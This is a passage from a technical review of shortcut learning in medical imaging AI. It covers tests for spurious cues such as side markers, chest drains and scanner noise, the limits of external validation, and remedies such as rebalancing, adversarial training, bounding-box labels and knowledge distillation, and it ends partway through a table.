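A network trained on X-rays with the lungs hidden may learn clues that it would otherwise ignore. The researchers therefore also took networks trained on complete X-rays and tested them on the altered ones. For every finding, these networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs showing. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut, but an image showing only the lungs omits some real signs of disease, because fluid collects at the edge of the lungs and an enlarged heart lies between them. Such an image is also less like the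 ones the network was trained on. The network's internal features were less similar to those for the complete X-ray when only the lungs were showing (0.76, where 1 means identical) than when the lungs were hidden (0.90).

The same test on eye photographs showed no apparent sign of a shortcut. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Using 1,345 photographs, the researchers obtained AUROCs of 0.78 with only the disc visible, 0.68 with the whole photograph, and 0.58 or 0.44 with the disc hidden.

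However, the networks may have been responding to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. Doctors instead compare the disc with the hollow at its centre. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in one group of photographs but not the other, the AUROC of the disc-only networks reached 1.0. This also showed the networks a ring of surrounding tissue they had not seen in training, so size may not be the whole explanation. Either way, hiding the rest of the image can't reveal a shortcut that lies inside the diseased area.

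### Varying how much the model encodes

Brown and colleagues developed a test called shortcut testing, or ShorT, for traits such as age that may be linked to disease for both good and bad reasons. They trained a disease-prediction network to also predict the patient's age, and used a weight to vary how strongly this second task shaped the features both tasks shared. Positive weights made the network encode more about age, and negative weights made it encode less. They trained the model five times at each of 25 weights, producing 125 versions.

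For each version, they measured how well the features predicted age and how much the rates of disease detection and false alarms changed with age. If the model uses age as a shortcut, these rates should change more with age in versions whose features predict age better.

They tested this on NIH X-rays with fluid around the lung as the disease. In the original data, the rank correlation between age encoding and inequality was weak but statistically significant (absolute value 0.22). They then discarded some X-rays to make patients with fluid about 11 years older on average than those without, and the correlation rose to 0.67. In a third version of the data, where the two groups had similar ages, there was no significant correlation.

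The experiment also shows why a probe alone isn't enough to tell whether a model relies on a shortcut. Among versions that predicted age equally well, to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age when the training data were balanced and 47% when they were skewed.

In a model that detected enlarged hearts on Stanford X-rays, how strongly the model encoded race was also correlated with inequality (0.47), and some versions were fairer than the original without a lower AUROC. In a model for skin conditions, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model encoded age strongly and performed unequally across ages. Yet the correlation between age encoding and inequality was not significant (0.18, p = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues concluded that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause. They may be right, but 0.18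 is close to the 0.22 that counted as a detection on the X-rays, so the two conclusions rest on a small difference.

The test requires training many versions of the model, so it takes a lot of computation and can't be run on a finished commercial product. It shows whether a given combination of data and training method produces a shortcut, but not how large the shortcut's effect is. Because it relies on differences in performance between groups, it could also miss a shortcut that harms every group equally.

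### What saliency maps miss

Saliency maps are quick to make and don't require the suspected shortcut to be recorded in the data, so developers often try them first. They have exposed real faults, such as COVID-19 detectors' reliance on side markers in the images. But *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) found that the maps are much less reliable when developers don't know which shortcut to look for.

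In one study, researchers planted a signal in one class of training images, including X-rays of children's hands used to estimate bone age. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They confirmed that the resulting networks relied on the signal by adding it to other images and checking that the prediction changed. They also trained comparison networks that did not rely on it. They then scored how closely each saliency map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the signal, with 1 meaning identical.

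On hand X-rays with the tag, maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and between 0.46 and 0.61 for networks that ignored it. An auditor could easily look at the maps from the second group and wrongly conclude that these networks used the tag too. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier that relied on a planted signal. When participants did not know about the signal, no type of explanation led them to reject the classifier conclusively. When they did know, the only type that worked was one that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user has already named. Auditing a medical device differs from judging a dog-breed classifier, but a real auditor is also unlikely to know the signal. *Explainer Divergence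 Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown signals.

Some explanation methods detect shortcuts better than others. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, added tags, bright vertical lines or dark corners to Stanford X-rays of enlarged hearts and compared six methods. Those that calculate how the output responds to small changes in each pixel did poorly, and one highlighted the added feature about equally whether or not the classifier used it. SHAP, which covers up patches of the image in different combinations and measures the effect, was excellent at finding the small tags but did poorly on the bright lines.

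The most balanced results came from Attri-Net, a classifier that makes a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on the maps. In a later test, *Attri-Net* (2024), researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" only to X-rays with enlarged hearts. The text appeared in the classifier's general picture of an enlarged heart and, faintly, in its picture of fluid in the lungs. The shortcut had spread to the second condition because the two often occur together.

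A map can also highlight the right place when the model uses the wrong feature there. In the glaucoma experiment, SHAP marked the optic disc, but it would have done the same for a network that used only the disc's size. A map is also unlikely to reveal a faint difference in noise between scanners, because that difference has no particular location.

To find diffuse shortcuts, the researchers who compared the sex-skewed and balanced networks combined maps from a whole test set. They ranked image regions by importance for the suspect network, a network trained on balanced data and a network trained to predict sex. If the suspect network's ranking resembles the sex network's more than the balanced network can explain, the suspect network is probably using some of the same evidence as the sex network. This extra resemblance shrank towards zero as they made the training data less skewed. But the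 method requires a recorded attribute and enough balanced data to train the comparison networks.

### Editing the image

The most direct test is to change one feature of an image and leave the rest alone, because any change in the output must then come from the edit. DeGrave and colleagues did this by hand, swapping the side markers on X-rays. Image generators can now edit features that are too complex to cut and paste.

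*RoentMod* describes an editor that adds a disease to a real chest X-ray following a short text instruction, such as "right upper lobe mass". Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic. For six diseases, the requested finding was present 89% to 99% of the time. The researchers dropped two others, emphysema and small lung nodules, which the editor added less reliably.

The researchers then took X-rays with no recorded disease, added one disease at a time, and measured how four existing models changed their scores for the other diseases. All four raised scores for diseases that had not been added. In Ark+, the model least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. In another model, ElixrB, scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points when the researchers added a different disease. The models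 may have learned that a patient with one visible disease is likely to have others.

But the edits often changed more than the requested disease. For most other diseases, 35% to 50% of the edited X-rays also showed an enlarged heart that hadn't been requested, and for fluid in the lungs, 92% did. A model that raised its score for an enlarged heart on such an image was often right. The editor may also leave traces that people can't see but a model might respond to. A good control would be to run the X-ray through the editor with an instruction that adds no disease and check that the scores stay the same.

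The results are still worrying, because unrequested heart enlargement doesn't explain why adding a mass raised the score for a hernia. But they are weaker evidence than results from swapping a marker or photographing a mole with and without ink, where everyone can see exactly what changed.

### Which test for which shortcut

| Shortcut | Tests likely to find it | Tests likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
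| Side marker on an X-ray | Hiding the lungs; swapping the marker | Matching on age and sex |
| Scanner or hospital texture | Data audit or matching, if the scanner is recorded | Saliency map; inspection by eye |
| Chest drain | Scores with and without drains; reversed test set | Data audit without drain labels |
| Ink or scale bar by a mole | Paired pictures of the same mole | AUROC on a random split |
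| Age, sex or race | Matching; shortcut testing | Saliency map; a probe used alone |
| Test orders and missing values | Data audit; scoring before the order | AUROC over the whole stay |
| Size of the optic disc | Changing the size | Hiding the rest of the eye; saliency map |

Data audits, probes, separate scores for each group, matching, shortcut testing and the combined maps all work only if someone has recorded or labelled the attribute. An auditor can hide part of the image, edit it or inspect ordinary saliency maps without that information, but must know where the disease should appear, think of the feature to edit, or recognise what a map highlights.

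Some methods can suggest possible shortcuts that nobody has listed. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) used a model to generate X-rays that exaggerate what the model associates with a disease. Treatment devices and bodily traits appeared alongside the disease in these images, and a radiologist then found many of the same features in real X-rays. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) aims to automate part of this work, because labelling suspicious features takes experts a lot of time. A person still has to recognise and name the feature.

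Shortcuts that are neither visible nor recorded are harder to find. Suppose a hospital updates its X-ray software in the same month that its emergency department starts sending sicker patients for X-rays. The new images have slightly different noise, and a model learns to associate that noise with disease. The noise also covers the lungs in the image, so hiding everything else won't expose the shortcut, and no radiologist will notice it on a saliency map. If the archive includes the date or software version of each X-ray, a simple data audit could find the link. If the hospital removed those details to protect patients' privacy, none of the tests above is likely to find it.

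## What does testing at other hospitals show, and what can it hide?

Testing a model at another hospital can expose a shortcut that nobody has thought of. For example, a model that relies on faint noise from X-ray software may do worse if the new hospital's software leaves different noise. But a lower score does not show why the model did worse, and some shortcuts work just as well at the new hospital, so the test does not reveal them.

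### How often scores fall

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies, published between 2015 and April 2021, that tested deep-learning programs on outside images. Of the 86 programs, 70 (81%) did worse on the outside images than on the developers' own. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 programs, and by at least 0.10 for 21 of those. Another 40 programs changed by less than 0.05, and only four improved by more than that (Ridley, *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*).

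The outside datasets were usually smaller, so chance must have moved many of these scores. But chance should raise about as many scores as it lowers, so it can't explain why scores fell clearly for 42 programs and rose for four. Yu and colleagues looked for study features associated with a larger drop and found none.

Researchers now run external tests more often than in the older review that Kelly and colleagues cite, where 6% of studies had one. How often depends heavily on the field, as four reviews from 2026 show:

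- In *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, which covers neurosurgical imaging, 69 of 91 studies (76%) had an external test.
- In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, the share was 18.8%. The reviewers suspect that teams with stronger models are more inclined to seek an external test, in which case published results understate the usual drop.
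- In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, 21 of 169 studies (12%) used another site or an independent group of patients. For 136 studies, the reviewers could not identify any independent test at all.
- In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, two of 61 studies (3%) had one.

Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues (2026) pooled 44 studies in *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*. Sensitivity was 94% in internal tests and 85% in external ones, while specificity was almost the same (91% and 92%). Commercial products found only 68% to 80% of fractures. These figures come from different programs tested on different patients, so they don't show how much any one program's performance dropped in external tests.

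For bleeding in the brain, Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, found that commercial systems did as well as research programs (sensitivity of 90% against 89%), but that sensitivity was 7% to 8% lower in clinical use than on benchmarks. The two reviews also use "external" differently. Husarek and colleagues count every study of a commercial product as external, because a company developed the product elsewhere, whereas Alhasan and colleagues label 15 of their 16 commercial studies as internal. Counts of external studies therefore can't be compared without checking how each review defines the term.

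Public documents often contain too little information to judge a product. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used GPT-4.1 to read the summaries of nearly all the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2025. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%, but the share with prospective tests stayed near 10%. Even when a device was tested at several sites, those hospitals may also have supplied training data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an earlier count of 691 devices, found that only 127 summaries reported where the testing took place, typically at four sites.

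In 2023, 66% of 173 radiology AI products certified in Europe had peer-reviewed evidence, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020 (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in radiology*). The share of papers with data from several centres rose from 30% to 41%. Of the newer papers, 45% were independent of the vendor.

### Why a lower score does not prove a shortcut

A model may do worse on new patients because they are harder to diagnose. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, describe a detector of neck fractures whose specificity fell from 94% to 70% on a group of older trauma patients, while its sensitivity barely changed (85% and 86%). Age-related changes in the bones or poorer scans may explain the extra false alarms, even if the detector was looking at the right place.

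A model can do worse on new data because it learned a shortcut or because the disease shows itself differently there, and sometimes it isn't clear which. A Parkinson's disease model in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* had a balanced accuracy of about 82% in its internal test and between 38% and 65% in languages left out of its training. It may have learned quirks of the recordings, or the signs of the disease may differ between languages.

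The new hospital may also define the disease differently. Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, trained a network on about 595,000 chest X-rays from three public archives. Its AUROC was 0.985 on held-out X-rays labelled from radiologists' routine reports. They then tested it on 430 patients in Geneva and Paris, whom a panel of experts had diagnosed using CT scans, laboratory results and the later course of the illness. The AUROC was about 0.74 in both cities.

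Specialist radiologists who read the same X-rays also scored low, between 0.72 and 0.78. Radiologists reading the patients' CT scans scored 0.82 in Geneva and 0.92 in Paris. A plain X-ray doesn't show every pneumonia, so no reader could have come close to 0.985 when graded against the panel's diagnosis. The researchers conclude that earlier studies overestimated their models' performance by grading them against radiologists' reports.

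The 0.985 may also be too high because the network may have been trained on other X-rays from some of the test patients. The paper describes a split of X-rays and doesn't mention keeping each patient's X-rays together. Neither explanation rules out a shortcut, but the drop of 0.25 doesn't measure a shortcut's effect.

The way a study handles doubtful images can change a model's score at another hospital. *Deep learning to detect acute respiratory distress syndrome on chest radiographs* (Sjoding, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector for a severe form of lung failure. Its AUROC was 0.92 at the University of Michigan and 0.88 at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors had marked some images "equivocal" and the main analysis counted these as healthy. Without those images, the AUROC there was 0.93. Leaving out the hardest images raises almost any model's score, so this result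 doesn't show that the labels caused the whole drop. A fair comparison would exclude equivocal images at both hospitals.

### The same model where the disease is rarer

A difference in disease rates can make a model much less useful even if it recognises the disease equally well. For example, a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% might be used at two hospitals where 34% and 1% of patients are ill, which are roughly the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and NIH in the data that Zech and colleagues used.

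| Per 1,000 patients | 34% ill | 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 340 | 10 |
| Ill patients the model flags | 306 | 9 |
| Healthy patients the model flags | 66 | 99 |
| All flags | 372 | 108 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 8% |

The model catches 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones at both hospitals, and its AUROC can stay the same. Yet 11 of every 12 flags at the second hospital are false alarms, while a doctor at the first can take a flag seriously.

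If the model gives a probability instead of a flag, it will overstate the risk at the second hospital, because a third of the patients in its training data were ill. If the hospitals differ only in disease rate, the developer can correct the probabilities with a simple formula, without retraining the model. The hospitals usually differ in other ways too. A hospital where 34% of patients have pneumonia probably also sees more severe cases, which are easier to spot, so sensitivity may change as well.

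### Why a steady score does not prove there is no shortcut

Hospitals do many things the same way, so a shortcut learned at one can also work at another. Suppose two hospitals each X-ray 80% of their pneumonia patients and 30% of their other patients in bed. A model that detects only whether an X-ray was taken in bed will have an AUROC of 0.75 at both, so an external test will seem to confirm that the model works. At a walk-in clinic, where nobody is X-rayed in bed, its AUROC will be 0.5.

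Chest drains, mutations that tend to occur together and some of the clues that COVID-19 detectors use raise the same problem. Testing at a second hospital of the same kind in the same country is therefore a weak way to find such shortcuts, however many patients the hospital supplies.

A shortcut may also stop working at the new hospital while the cases there are easier, so the model's score hardly changes. External scores sometimes rise instead. In *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for a cancer of the eye, one study's AUROC rose from 0.864 internally to 0.931 at another clinic. The reviewers suggest that the disease may have developed at different rates in the two groups of patients. Pearson mentions an outside set of breast ultrasound images that turned out to contain very straightforward examples in *Most imaging AI algorithms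 perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*.

In *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Prostate Cancer Biochemical Recurrence*, the pooled AUROC was 0.86 in internal tests and 0.84 in external ones, and the difference was not significant. This makes a scanner-specific shortcut less likely in those models, but it does little to rule out shortcuts based on practices the hospitals share.

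### Evidence that separates the explanations

Comparing the two hospitals' patient ages, scanners and disease rates can't identify the source of the error on its own, according to *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*. It is a natural start, but the checks below are more specific.

| Possible cause of a drop | Further check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
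| Harder patients | Radiologists read the same images | Their scores fall too |
| Different labels | One team relabels both sets by the same rule | The gap closes |
| Different disease rate | Compare the AUROC with the share of correct flags | Only the share of correct flags changes |
| Overfitting | Test new patients from the training hospital | The score falls there too |
| Shortcut | Build a matched test set at the training hospital | The score falls there too |

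The last check can be done at a single hospital, as it was for the New York hip-fracture model. DeGrave and colleagues used the second check when they relabelled their Spanish X-rays.

Another option is to train a fresh model on the new hospital's patients. If it does no better than the imported model, the cases there are probably harder. If it does much better, either something in the imported model failed to transfer or the fresh model has learned its own shortcuts. A matched test set would be needed to rule out those shortcuts.

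When a model's score holds steady at another hospital, the useful test is on patients for whom the usual link between the suspected shortcut and the diagnosis is broken, as in Rudolph and colleagues' reversed test for chest drains. Developers can also deliberately choose external sites that work differently, such as an outpatient clinic for a model trained on inpatients.

### Should one model work everywhere?

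Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* that a model can be worth using at one hospital even if it fails at others. They imagine a large hospital A that builds a model to predict which patients will catch a contagious gut infection on the ward. The model works well there and helps staff prevent outbreaks. A rural hospital B adopts it, but it fails there because hospital B doesn't have hospital A's programme to restrict antibiotics. They see no reason for hospital A to stop using the model.

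Some researchers argue that models built to work at every hospital are often mediocre at all of them, because much of what predicts a patient's outcome depends on local practice. For example, many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, so a model that predicts death there is largely predicting that decision, which hospitals make differently. There is some evidence for this view in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a 2026 study of intensive care in which simple models trained only on local data often beat complex models trained elsewhere.

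In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) note that developers often choose external datasets because they are available, and that passing one or two such tests does not guarantee that a model will work at the next hospital. They would question how a model that predicts readmission could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how differently those places care for patients. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records, run it silently on current patients, adjust it, and repeat the test at intervals.

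In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah says that models based on biology alone should work the same way for everyone, while for others it may be better to share the method for building a local model. By that standard, failure at another hospital needs explaining for a detector of collapsed lungs, but not for a forecast of how many beds a ward will need.

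But many models mix the two. Hospital A's infection model uses a local policy, which is a good clue there as long as the policy lasts. Futoma and colleagues accept this and say that hospital A should update the model if it drops the policy. But someone has to know that the model depends on the policy, and local testing won't reveal this because every local test patient was treated under it too.

Suppose a hospital's sepsis model relies on doctors' orders for lactate tests, and passes its local test every January. In March, the hospital starts measuring lactate in everyone with a fever, and the model's alerts get worse that week. The next test will catch this, but by then the hospital may have had ten months of bad alerts. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that new equipment and changing patient populations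 can also worsen a model's performance, even at the centre that trained it.

Repeated local testing is also rare, and it is hard for small hospitals. None of the 169 kidney-disease studies included a separate test on patients from a later period. A hospital that sees 1,000 patients a year, 1% of them ill, has ten cases a year to test on. If the model finds nine of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 60% and 98%. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021), in *Generalisability through local validation*, warn that leaving out regions with little data may deepen global health inequity. Those regions are also the least able to run their own tests.

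I would not treat the two kinds of test as rivals.

Local tests show whether a model works at one hospital at the time of testing, while external tests at hospitals with different practices show which practices it depends on. If a hospital knows that its sepsis model failed wherever lactate testing was routine, it would know to retest the model when it makes lactate testing routine itself, rather than wait for the next scheduled test.

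## Can shortcuts be removed by changing the data or the training?

A hospital can use external tests to decide when to retest its model, but these tests don't remove shortcuts. A developer who finds a shortcut before release can try to rebuild the model without it by changing the training cases, their labels or the training method.

### Collecting ill and healthy patients from the same place

If ill and healthy patients come from the same hospitals in the same months, a model can no longer tell them apart by the scanner or the lettering on the images. The clearest comparison is between two COVID-19 detectors. The one trained on Henry Ford patients did about as well at other hospitals as at its own, while the one trained on COVIDx fell from a perfect score to little better than guessing.

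Collecting data this way takes time and usually yields fewer images. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, note that careful curation can still improve results on outside data when it leaves a smaller dataset. (Preserved-site cross-validation, by contrast, gives a more honest score but leaves the training data as they were.)

Collecting data from one place doesn't remove links that exist in every hospital, such as the one between collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and chest drains. For those, developers also have to select patients by treatment, as Wang and colleagues did in Taipei. They point out that an earlier model by Niehues and colleagues scored 0.92, but about half of its pneumothorax images contained drains, so it is unclear how much the drains contributed to that score.

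### Balancing the cases a developer already has

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 X-rays, of which 475 show men with fluid around the lung, 475 show women without it, 25 show women with it and 25 show men without it. A model that predicts fluid from the patient's sex alone is right 95% of the time. Inverse-frequency weighting gives each X-ray a weight proportional to one divided by the size of its group. A woman with fluid then counts 19 times as much as a man with fluid (475 ÷ 25), all four groups contribute equally, and the model's weighted accuracy is only 50%.

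Müller and Berens got the same effect by repeating the rarer X-rays during training. They selected Stanford X-rays so that 95% followed one pattern linking sex with fluid, then tested the networks on X-rays where the pattern was reversed. The AUROC was 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.84 when the rarer X-rays were repeated.

Reweighting requires a label for the suspected shortcut on every image. It also gives heavy weight to the few patients who break the pattern, so mislabelling one does 19 times as much damage as mislabelling a common case. Discarding common cases instead avoids that problem but wastes data, which is probably why it sometimes made Compton and colleagues' models worse.

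*SpurCon* (2026) reduces the labelling work by predicting the shortcut labels from a few examples. It then uses a weighted form of training that draws together the features of images with the same diagnosis. On a public set of skin images, a simple baseline had higher average accuracy than SpurCon but zero accuracy in its worst group.

### Cropping the image or marking the disease

Cropping an image to the organ removes lettering and borders. Teixeira and colleagues found that this lowered their COVID-19 scores, and they consider the lower scores more realistic, but cropping did not fully hide where an image came from.

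*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the whole image. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the classifier's heat maps from outlines of the lungs, and the classifier is penalised when the two look different. The method needs outlines only for the training images. The researchers report that the classifier's attention moved towards the lungs, but this is weak evidence that it stopped using shortcuts, because the contrast inside the lungs can also reveal the image's source.

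A more expensive option is to mark where the disease appears on each training image. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, had radiologists draw boxes around the signs of nine conditions on 34,501 chest X-rays. Two radiologists labelled each X-ray, and a senior colleague settled disagreements about the boxes. The researchers trained one network on yes-or-no labels for each condition and another on the boxes.

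With at least 40% of the training data, the two networks did about equally well on held-out patients from the same archive. On outside collections, the AUROCs were:

| Finding | Outside collection | Yes-or-no labels | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | NIH | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Fracture | Spain | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Nodule | Spain | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Pneumonia | Spain | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Enlarged heart | Spain | 0.91 | 0.91 |
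| Fluid around the lung | Spain | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The network trained on yes-or-no labels had scored 0.93 for fractures on its own archive, but it lost this apparent skill on the NIH X-rays. Adding 179,919 Stanford X-rays with yes-or-no labels left its fracture score at 0.51 on the NIH images and raised it only to 0.58 on the Spanish ones. It also lowered the score for four of the nine conditions on the original archive. Boxes helped most with small findings that can appear almost anywhere. A network trained on boxes for only 5,763 X-rays scored 0.66 for fractures on the NIH images and 0.74 on the Spanish ones.

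The networks also differed in other ways, since the box network had a newer design and used larger images. But those advantages should have helped on the original archive too, where the scores were similar. The box network still lost accuracy on outside images, and Luo and colleagues believe it still relied on shortcuts, though to a lesser degree. They leave open whether the gain justifies the radiologists' time.

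### Training a model to ignore the source

Adversarial training, which Yang and colleagues used to hide demographic traits, can also hide an image's source. The model minimises

disease error − λ × source error

where the source error is that of the second network, which tries to recognise the source from the model's features, and λ sets how much hiding the source matters. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) used this method to hide an X-ray's projection. The resulting pneumonia model did better at an outside hospital than an ordinary one and than earlier methods of handling confounders. The same treatment could harm a model for enlarged hearts, since a reader needs the projection to judge the heart's size.

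A related approach splits the features into two parts, one for predicting the disease and one for predicting the attribute, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. One measure of this dependence is distance correlation, which compares how far apart pairs of images lie in each part and is zero only when the parts are independent. Mutual information can also detect any dependence, but estimating it requires an extra network.

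Müller and Berens compared these methods on the Stanford X-rays in which sex and fluid were strongly linked. The fourth column shows how accurately a simple classifier could recognise sex from the features meant for the disease, where guessing gives 50%.

| Method | AUROC, no link in test | AUROC, link reversed | Sex recognised | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
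| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |

Rebalancing, the simplest method, did almost as well as any other. The more elaborate methods removed more information about sex, but this made little difference to diagnosis. The choice of method mattered more on eye scans in which the researchers had planted a faint filter pattern. When the link between the pattern and the diagnosis was reversed, the AUROC was 0.74 for ordinary training, 0.90 for rebalancing and 0.98 for rebalancing with distance correlation.

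These results are for one known shortcut and a very strong link, and the gains were generally smaller when the link was moderate. Corrections that work at the training hospital may also fail elsewhere. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift* reports that corrections for demographic gaps often did not carry over to other hospitals.

### When source and diagnosis coincide completely

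Every method in the table learned from the 5% of X-rays that broke the pattern, but some datasets have no such cases. For example, if all the ill patients come from hospital A and all the healthy ones from hospital B, the source label and the diagnosis carry the same information.

If every training patient from source A has pneumonia and none from source B does, a rule that recognises pneumonia and a rule that recognises A's side marker give identical answers on every training case, so nothing in the data favours one over the other. Repeating or reweighting cases cannot balance the data because there are no ill patients from B. Adversarial training penalises features that predict the source, but any feature that predicts the diagnosis here predicts the source equally well, so removing source information also removes the information needed for diagnosis. Splitting the features into two independent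 sets, one for diagnosis and one for source, fails too, because the two labels are identical and independent sets cannot both predict them.

More X-rays of ill patients from hospital A and healthy patients from hospital B would not help a model tell signs of disease from signs of the hospital. Training requires other information, such as boxes a radiologist has drawn around the disease, X-rays of a few healthy patients from A and ill ones from B, or a model that has already learned to recognise disease from better data.

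### Starting from a disease without the shortcut

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, deliberately created complete links of this kind. Their main data came from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. In one version of the training set, heart failure coincided exactly with older age. Other versions used sex, body-mass index, race or a pacemaker. The test set had no such link.

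A network trained on data in which heart failure coincided with sex had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for one trained on a similar number of patients without the link. For pneumonia, the same manipulation lowered the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.53 in the Boston archive and from 0.82 to 0.63 in the Stanford archive. Only the link with pacemakers did not measurably reduce performance, but few patients had one.

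The remedy was to train the network on a related disease first. The researchers pretrained it on the two public archives, then on pneumonia in their own patients, where the diagnosis was not tied to the attribute. They then froze every layer except the last, which they trained on the skewed heart-failure data. Pneumonia and heart failure can both put fluid in the lungs, so features learned for one can help detect the other. The last layer also has only about a thousand parameters, which leaves it little capacity to learn a new way of detecting age.

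In the data skewed by age, this raised the AUROC from 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77) to 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). The test had only 111 patients, but the method beat ordinary training for every attribute. Retraining more of the network made the results worse. The method does not require attribute labels for the heart-failure patients, but it needs data on a related disease without the link. It also removes the shortcut only partially, because frozen features can still contain a patient's age or sex, and the last layer may use them.

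### Learning from a teacher trained on clean data

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) train a small "teacher" network on clean images and use it to guide a "student" trained on the larger, contaminated set. Simple classifiers attached at several depths turn each network's features into a diagnosis. Training penalizes the student for wrong answers and for differing from the teacher at each depth.

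Researchers added three kinds of mark to Stanford X-rays: faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, and a square whose position varied. The mark appeared in every training image with a collapsed lung and in none without. They trained a teacher network on a fifth of the data, without marks, and a student network to match it. On test images where the mark no longer predicted the diagnosis, ordinary training gave AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.55, and the student scored 0.69 to 0.76. A network trained entirely on clean images scored 0.71 to 0.76, so the student recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Students that matched just the teacher's final output scored only 0.61 to 0.68.

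CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, also worked against the moving square (0.76) but not the noise (0.53). The researchers left out two group-based methods because the link was complete.

In a parallel experiment, as few as 56 clean skin images gave some protection. But the teacher's images must be clean. The student got noticeably worse when noise or the fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's positive images, although the moving square did little harm even at 15%. The "clean" X-rays were free only of the planted marks. They came from an archive in which many X-rays of collapsed lungs show chest drains, so a teacher could still pass on that shortcut.

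### Does pretraining on medical images help?

Developers often start with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared ImageNet with RadImageNet, which contains CT, MRI and ultrasound images, as the starting point. The researchers added a shortcut to images with the disease in the training data and to images without it in the test data.

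Networks pretrained on photographs and on medical images performed similarly on ordinary test sets, but those pretrained on medical images usually lost less accuracy when the shortcut was reversed. When the shortcut was a text tag planted on CT scans, reversing it lowered the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.02 for the network pretrained on photographs and to 0.22 for the one pretrained on medical images. When it was a barely visible smoothing filter, the AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for the network pretrained on photographs and from 0.83 to 0.60 for the one pretrained on medical images.

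Medical pretraining reduced the harm from the tag but did not make the model safe, because an AUROC of 0.22 is still far worse than guessing. It gave no advantage against noise in chest X-rays, possibly because RadImageNet contains no X-rays. When the diagnosis was linked to the patient's sex, the advantage was smaller but still statistically significant.

### Which remedies have faced real shortcuts?

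When researchers plant a mark in images, it looks much the same in every image and they know exactly where it is. Experiments on age or sex are more realistic because patients really have these traits, but the researchers usually strengthened the link between the trait and the disease. Researchers have tested only some remedies on shortcuts as they occur in hospital data.

| Remedy | Shortcut in the experiments | What the remedy needs |
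|---|---|---|
| Patients from the same source | Natural: source of COVID-19 X-rays | New data collection |
| Cropping | Natural: lettering on COVID-19 X-rays | Outlines of the organ |
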